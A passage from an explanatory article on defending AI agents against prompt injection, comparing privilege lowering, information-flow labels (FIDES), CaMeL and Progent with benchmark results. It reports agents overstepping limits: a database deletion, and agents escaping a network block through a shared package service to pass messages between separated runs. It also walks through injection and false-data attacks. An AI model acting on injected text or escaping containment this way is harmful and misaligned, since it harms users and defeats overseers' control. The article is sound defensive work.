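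Some failures appear only in the vendor's logs. Eykholt and colleagues note that outsiders could use their own repositories to test injections against one of the IBM products before attacking a more valuable target. The target's owner wouldn't see those tests, but the vendor could look for them across all its customers and warn the ones at risk.

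## Controls on authority and data flow

None of the four controls checks whether text from a particular source is allowed to cause a particular action on particular data. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, text from a contributor to Website caused a read in Payroll, and nothing in the system checked whether it was allowed to. Several designs now make this check in ordinary software outside the model, so a misled model can't skip it.

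### Lowering an agent's authority after it reads

David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the reviewer's agent has read the contributor's pull request, it may do only what the contributor may do. The contributor has no rights in Payroll, so the agent loses access to the confidential page even if nobody notices the hidden comment. It can still comment on the change in Website.

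To be safe, an agent that reads a text should keep only the rights that the user and the text's author share. Otherwise, it would gain rights the user lacks by reading a senior colleague's document. If it reads text from several authors, it keeps only the rights that the user and all of them share, so a long discussion thread could leave it with almost none. The software must also reliably identify who wrote each text.

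Customer support is a harder case because customers can't query the order database. An agent that has read a customer's ticket therefore couldn't query it either, even to answer a question about a late delivery. The company could give each customer a right to look up only their own orders and let the agent inherit that right. An instruction injected in the ticket would then give access only to records that its author could already see.

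Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, looks at what an agent can do instead of whose text it has read. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that an outsider may have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

A task that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the last property on the list covers any change an agent makes, so the list addresses sabotage as well as theft. A company could comply by letting an agent read tickets and query the data warehouse while having an employee send the reply.

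The rule is easy to apply when someone sets up an agent, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. As far as the published accounts show, the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had not read any text from an attacker, so the rule would have let it run unsupervised.

### Labels on a ticket, a table and an email

The Rule of Two sets what an agent may do for a whole session, whereas information-flow control works on each action. It labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks flows that the labels forbid. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES, a version for agents, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

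Each piece of data has two labels, one listing who may have written it and the other listing who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result's possible writers are the union of the two writer lists, because any of those people could have influenced it. Its permitted readers are the intersection of the two reader lists, because it may reveal something from either piece. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the same groups could write to the documents, all four are possible writers of the summary.

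The list of writers is often simplified to "trusted" or "untrusted", and the list of readers to "public" or "secret". Combined data is then untrusted if any part is untrusted, and secret if any part is secret.

Suppose that Ana asks an agent to compare a public support ticket with a private customer table, which only she and Ben may read. The ticket contains an instruction to email the table to an outside address. The agent's context, meaning all the text its model has received so far, changes labels as it works:

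| Agent's next step | Has the context included outsiders' text? | Who may read everything in the context? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public ticket | No | Anyone | Allow |
| Query the private table | Yes | Anyone | Allow |
| Email the table to the outside address | Yes | Ana and Ben | Refuse |
| Email a summary to Ben | Yes | Ana and Ben | Allow |

The labels in each row describe the context just before the step. The decisions follow a policy from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES. An agent may send data if it decided to do so in a trusted context, or if every recipient may read the data. The outside address meets neither condition. Ben may read the data, so the agent may write to him even though the ticket could have influenced the email. He might still receive a false statement that the attacker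 wrote, but not a secret he isn't entitled to.

The same policy also blocks some legitimate work. If Ana asks the agent to tell the customer when an order will arrive, and the date is in the private table, the software has to block the message because the customer isn't on the table's list of readers. Information-flow control therefore allows authorised exceptions. Declassification permits the release of specified private information, such as the delivery date. Endorsement lets someone treat specified untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

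More detailed labels reduce the need for exceptions. The company could label each row of the table separately and add that row's customer to its readers. The agent could then send customers their own records. But if the agent read two customers' rows in the same context, only Ana and Ben would be readers of both, so it couldn't send either customer anything based on that context.

Costa and colleagues prove that their checks stop forbidden data from flowing directly into an action's result, provided that the labels are correct. An observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. For example, if an agent posts a public notice only when a private bank balance is negative, anyone who sees the notice can infer that the balance is negative, even if the notice doesn't include it. Preventing this would essentially mean banning publicly visible calls after any private read,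 which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

### Planning before reading

With labels alone, one untrusted email can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES avoids some of these restrictions by storing untrusted results in variables. The model that plans the task receives a variable name such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to a tool, but not the email itself. A second model, which has no tools, can read and summarise the contents. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023.

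CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, settles the whole plan before any model reads untrusted content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a Python program and a "quarantined" model that handles the untrusted data. For a request to summarise today's tickets and email the result to a manager, the program might look like this:

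```python
tickets = get_tickets(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

The task then runs in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the program. It hasn't seen any tickets.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the tickets and stores them in `tickets`.
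3. The quarantined model reads the tickets and writes the summary. It can't call tools, so an instruction in a ticket can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records that `summary` came from the tickets.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the body against a security policy.

A malicious ticket can't add an export to this plan, because the program already exists when the ticket is read. It can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. If the program took the recipient's address from a ticket, an attacker could choose the address without changing any steps, so the policy check has to catch that.

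The drawback is that many tasks depend on what the agent reads. Nobody can write a complete plan for "do what Alice asks in her email" without reading the email. FIDES lets its planning model inspect a variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the agent then loses access to some tools.

The planning model can instead restrict the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers. To find out whether any email requests a meeting, it needs only a yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. The planning model can then have the quarantined model put the date and participants into a calendar request, and never has to read the email. An attacker could still create a false meeting, but couldn't use that one bit to describe a new task.

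Researchers have since extended CaMeL to other kinds of agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* looks at systems in which one agent queries a database and reports to another that coordinates the work. If the coordinator treats the report as untrusted data, an instruction hidden in the database can't change the coordinator's plan. This addresses the weakness Mohiuddin demonstrated, where one agent trusted another's message.

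Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model prepare branches in advance for every situation it expects. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers couldn't add instructions to the plan, but a deceptive screen could make the agent take the wrong branch, for example to a malicious website.

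CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to tests in *ToolFence* (2026), because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary choice of tool.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't change how the agent plans. An operator can put the check in a gateway or in the agent's own code. For a review of Website, the rules could let the agent read the pull request and comment on it, but not open a wiki page in Payroll.

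*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes letting the agent read emails and use Slack. This change needs approval because it expands the agent's permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rule-writing model narrows the rule to allow messages to that account only, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks this because no rule allows the agent to send email.

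The rule-writing model reads tool results too, so an injection could mislead it. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one using a solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. If it finds one, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, it counts as a narrowing. Without approval, the agent's permissions can't grow, whatever the model has read.

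*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because malicious tool results might lead it to relax its rules. Progent's solver prevents this only if the person or program that reviews proposals to relax the rules rejects the bad ones.

Progent also doesn't track where data came from. A rule that lets an agent email a customer allows any text in the message, including another customer's records, unless someone writes a condition on the text itself. Labels suit that problem better, but Progent is easier to add to an existing agent and can stop calls unrelated to the task even when nobody has labelled any data.

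### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. The "ordinary" agent in this table puts every tool result straight into the model's context. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers' policy allowed and cases that they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. Completion rates are for runs with no attack.

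| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, policy enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing the policy stopped the attacks on both agents. With the policy enforced, the ordinary agent's average completion rate over the four environments fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered only part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the policy grew from 8 to 16 points.

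Some of the lost tasks would fail even with a better model. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with 10% or less of the travel and office tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The zeros also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A company has to label its data without that knowledge, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts would get past the policy.

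Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Task completion stayed close to that of the undefended agent. In these tests, all proposed expansions were approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

Progent had higher completion rates than FIDES, but the two studies used different benchmark setups, and Progent let agents take some actions based on untrusted text that the FIDES policy would block. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that Progent is the better defence.

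AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fairly weak. In the Progent tests, they succeeded only 4.8% of the time against MetaSecAlign with no other defence, although the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat that model. Rewording an injection doesn't change what a fixed rule blocks, but an adaptive attacker can look for harmful calls that the rules allow, or try to influence the model that writes the rules.

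### What current products use

Widely used products tend to rely on approval prompts, permission rules and sandboxes. Kolluri and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot ask a person to confirm consequential actions. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only calls on its own and asks for approval before making others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

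These checks apply mainly to the action and only partly to the text that caused it. GitHub's lockdown mode is closer to a rule about sources, because it filters what an agent reads according to who wrote it.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular open-source agents that run on a user's own machine: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and Nvidia's NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context, even though IronClaw makes security a main goal and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment. All four also enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took over that code could presumably bypass the rules.

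Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands, three established tools for building or running agents. On a version of AgentDojo rebuilt with MCP servers, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. These results show that Progent works with existing software, but the researchers did the integration themselves, and their tests don't show that anyone uses it in production.

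*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model that decides for itself what the user has authorised may decide wrongly even when nobody attacks it, because requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous. A check outside the model applies limits that someone has stated explicitly. The paper accepts that such checks take engineering work and can stop useful tasks, drawbacks that might reasonably lead a vendor to prefer improving its model.

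### Labels that spread to everything

The drop from 84% to 42% illustrates the main objection to information-flow control. A language model mixes all its input, so the safe assumption is that everything it writes depends on everything it has read. After it reads a few emails and web pages, all its output is labelled untrusted and almost nobody is permitted to read it. The labels are then correct but no longer help distinguish one action from another.

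*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem and suggests three lines of research. Labels could record how much a source influenced an output, instead of only whether it might have. Software could remove or change an input and check whether the agent's action changes. Researchers could trace an input's influence inside the model. All three would give estimates, so a company would still have to decide how much influence from an outsider is acceptable.

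Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method. Software identifies which messages a response drew on, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have less restrictive labels because the model didn't receive the other messages. This requires at least one more call to the model.

Companies can also limit the spread by starting a new session for each unrelated task. An agent that reads tickets in the morning doesn't need them in its context when it prepares a payroll report in the afternoon.

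### Policies for open-ended tasks

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's permissions are harder to list in advance because its user describes a new task each time, and the task may change along the way. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a more flexible agent gives attackers more opportunities. Rules are easiest to write for a workflow that a developer has fixed in advance, but an agent is least necessary there.

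Progent has a language model write the rules, so their quality is limited by the model's judgement. Most of its remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules that drew on additional knowledge of the tasks reduced the failure rate to zero.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes translating policies into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem. A policy such as "do not share sensitive data" has to become exact rules before software can enforce it, and what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. According to the paper, existing systems usually leave the translation to a language model and don't verify the result. Software can therefore reliably enforce a rule that is wrong. The paper calls for translation methods whose errors researchers can measure and limit.

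*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security without a list of permitted disclosures. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything beyond what the imaginary agent would reveal. For example, if Ana asks the agent to send a customer an order date, both agents reveal the date, so it doesn't count as a leak. The definition covers only the harm an injection adds, so an agent can meet it even if the task itself was a bad idea.

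### False data without an injected instruction

A defence that prevents a model from following instructions in untrusted text does not prevent it from treating false information in that text as true. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks in which a model mistakes untrusted text for trusted information, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent continues with the user's task but acts on the false information.

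In one demonstration, an attacker's GitHub comment misled coding agents including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into treating it as the project maintainer's, and they ran malicious commands. In another, false data led an agent to merge a pull request without reviewing the code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

Against the strongest agent defences in the study, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Defences that separate instructions from data don't address false-data attacks, because these attacks get the agent to treat untrusted data as trusted.

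Some of the controls above should still help. A policy that blocks every consequential action after an agent has read an outsider's text does not depend on the model identifying the author correctly. The risk returns when the policy makes an exception for maintainers and relies on the model to identify them. The software should get the author's name from GitHub's own records and keep it separate from the comment.

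This control protects facts that a service can confirm, but it can't protect an agent from a false complaint, a misleading product review or a wrong figure in a supplier's invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave this risk, because false data can end up in a tool's arguments. Before the agent can send a payment, the company might compare the amount with its own purchase order.

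### Approval by habit

All of these designs leave some decisions to a person. Someone who sees dozens of harmless approval prompts a day may stop reading them, as Invariant Labs observed about users who always allow tool calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the weaknesses a secure design must account for.

The most practical remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's rule updates needed approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that studies of information-flow control have overlooked this benefit. Those studies compare a protected agent that never asks for approval with an unprotected one that, in a real product, would ask a person about each consequential action.

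They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, which takes the policy into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It also completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, but the steps in WASP's tasks never depend on what the agent reads.

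PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But one mistaken endorsement then authorises every instruction in the email. The reviewer in the Azure DevOps demonstration might well have endorsed the pull request, because the browser didn't display the hidden comment. A person who endorses a text should see exactly what the model will receive.

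These results count approval prompts and don't measure how well people answer them. Kolluri and colleagues ran harmless tasks and assumed the user would approve each request. Progent's zero came from a reviewer who examined every rule, which is more care than most employees could give during a working day. Approval is probably most useful for a few serious actions, such as deleting a production database, when the prompt names the target and shows which text led to the request.

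### Actions that bypass the gateway

A gateway can refuse only the calls that pass through it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent's proxy can't control tools built into an agent, such as its file editor or command line, if they don't use MCP. Putting the check inside the agent's code covers those tools too, but requires access to the code.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to answer a stronger version of this objection, that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any outside control. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct internet connections but let them fetch software packages through a shared service, which could make outside requests for them. The agents also used the service to pass messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

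The paper attributes the escape to an incomplete boundary. The shared service gave the agents more access than they needed, and nothing checked what they did through it. The paper concedes that such boundaries are hard to build, especially around large, general-purpose services, but argues that explicit rules are still easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can read the rules and check them against a specification, and if enforcement works, removing a permission can't allow an action that the rules previously blocked.

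This is a good reason to prefer explicit rules, but it doesn't show that any particular boundary is complete. Before relying on a gateway, a company should list every other way its agent can act, including the command line, the browser, shared storage and services that make requests on its behalf, then remove those routes or put equivalent checks on them. The gateway also needs strong protection, because an attacker who controls it can change the rules for every service behind it.
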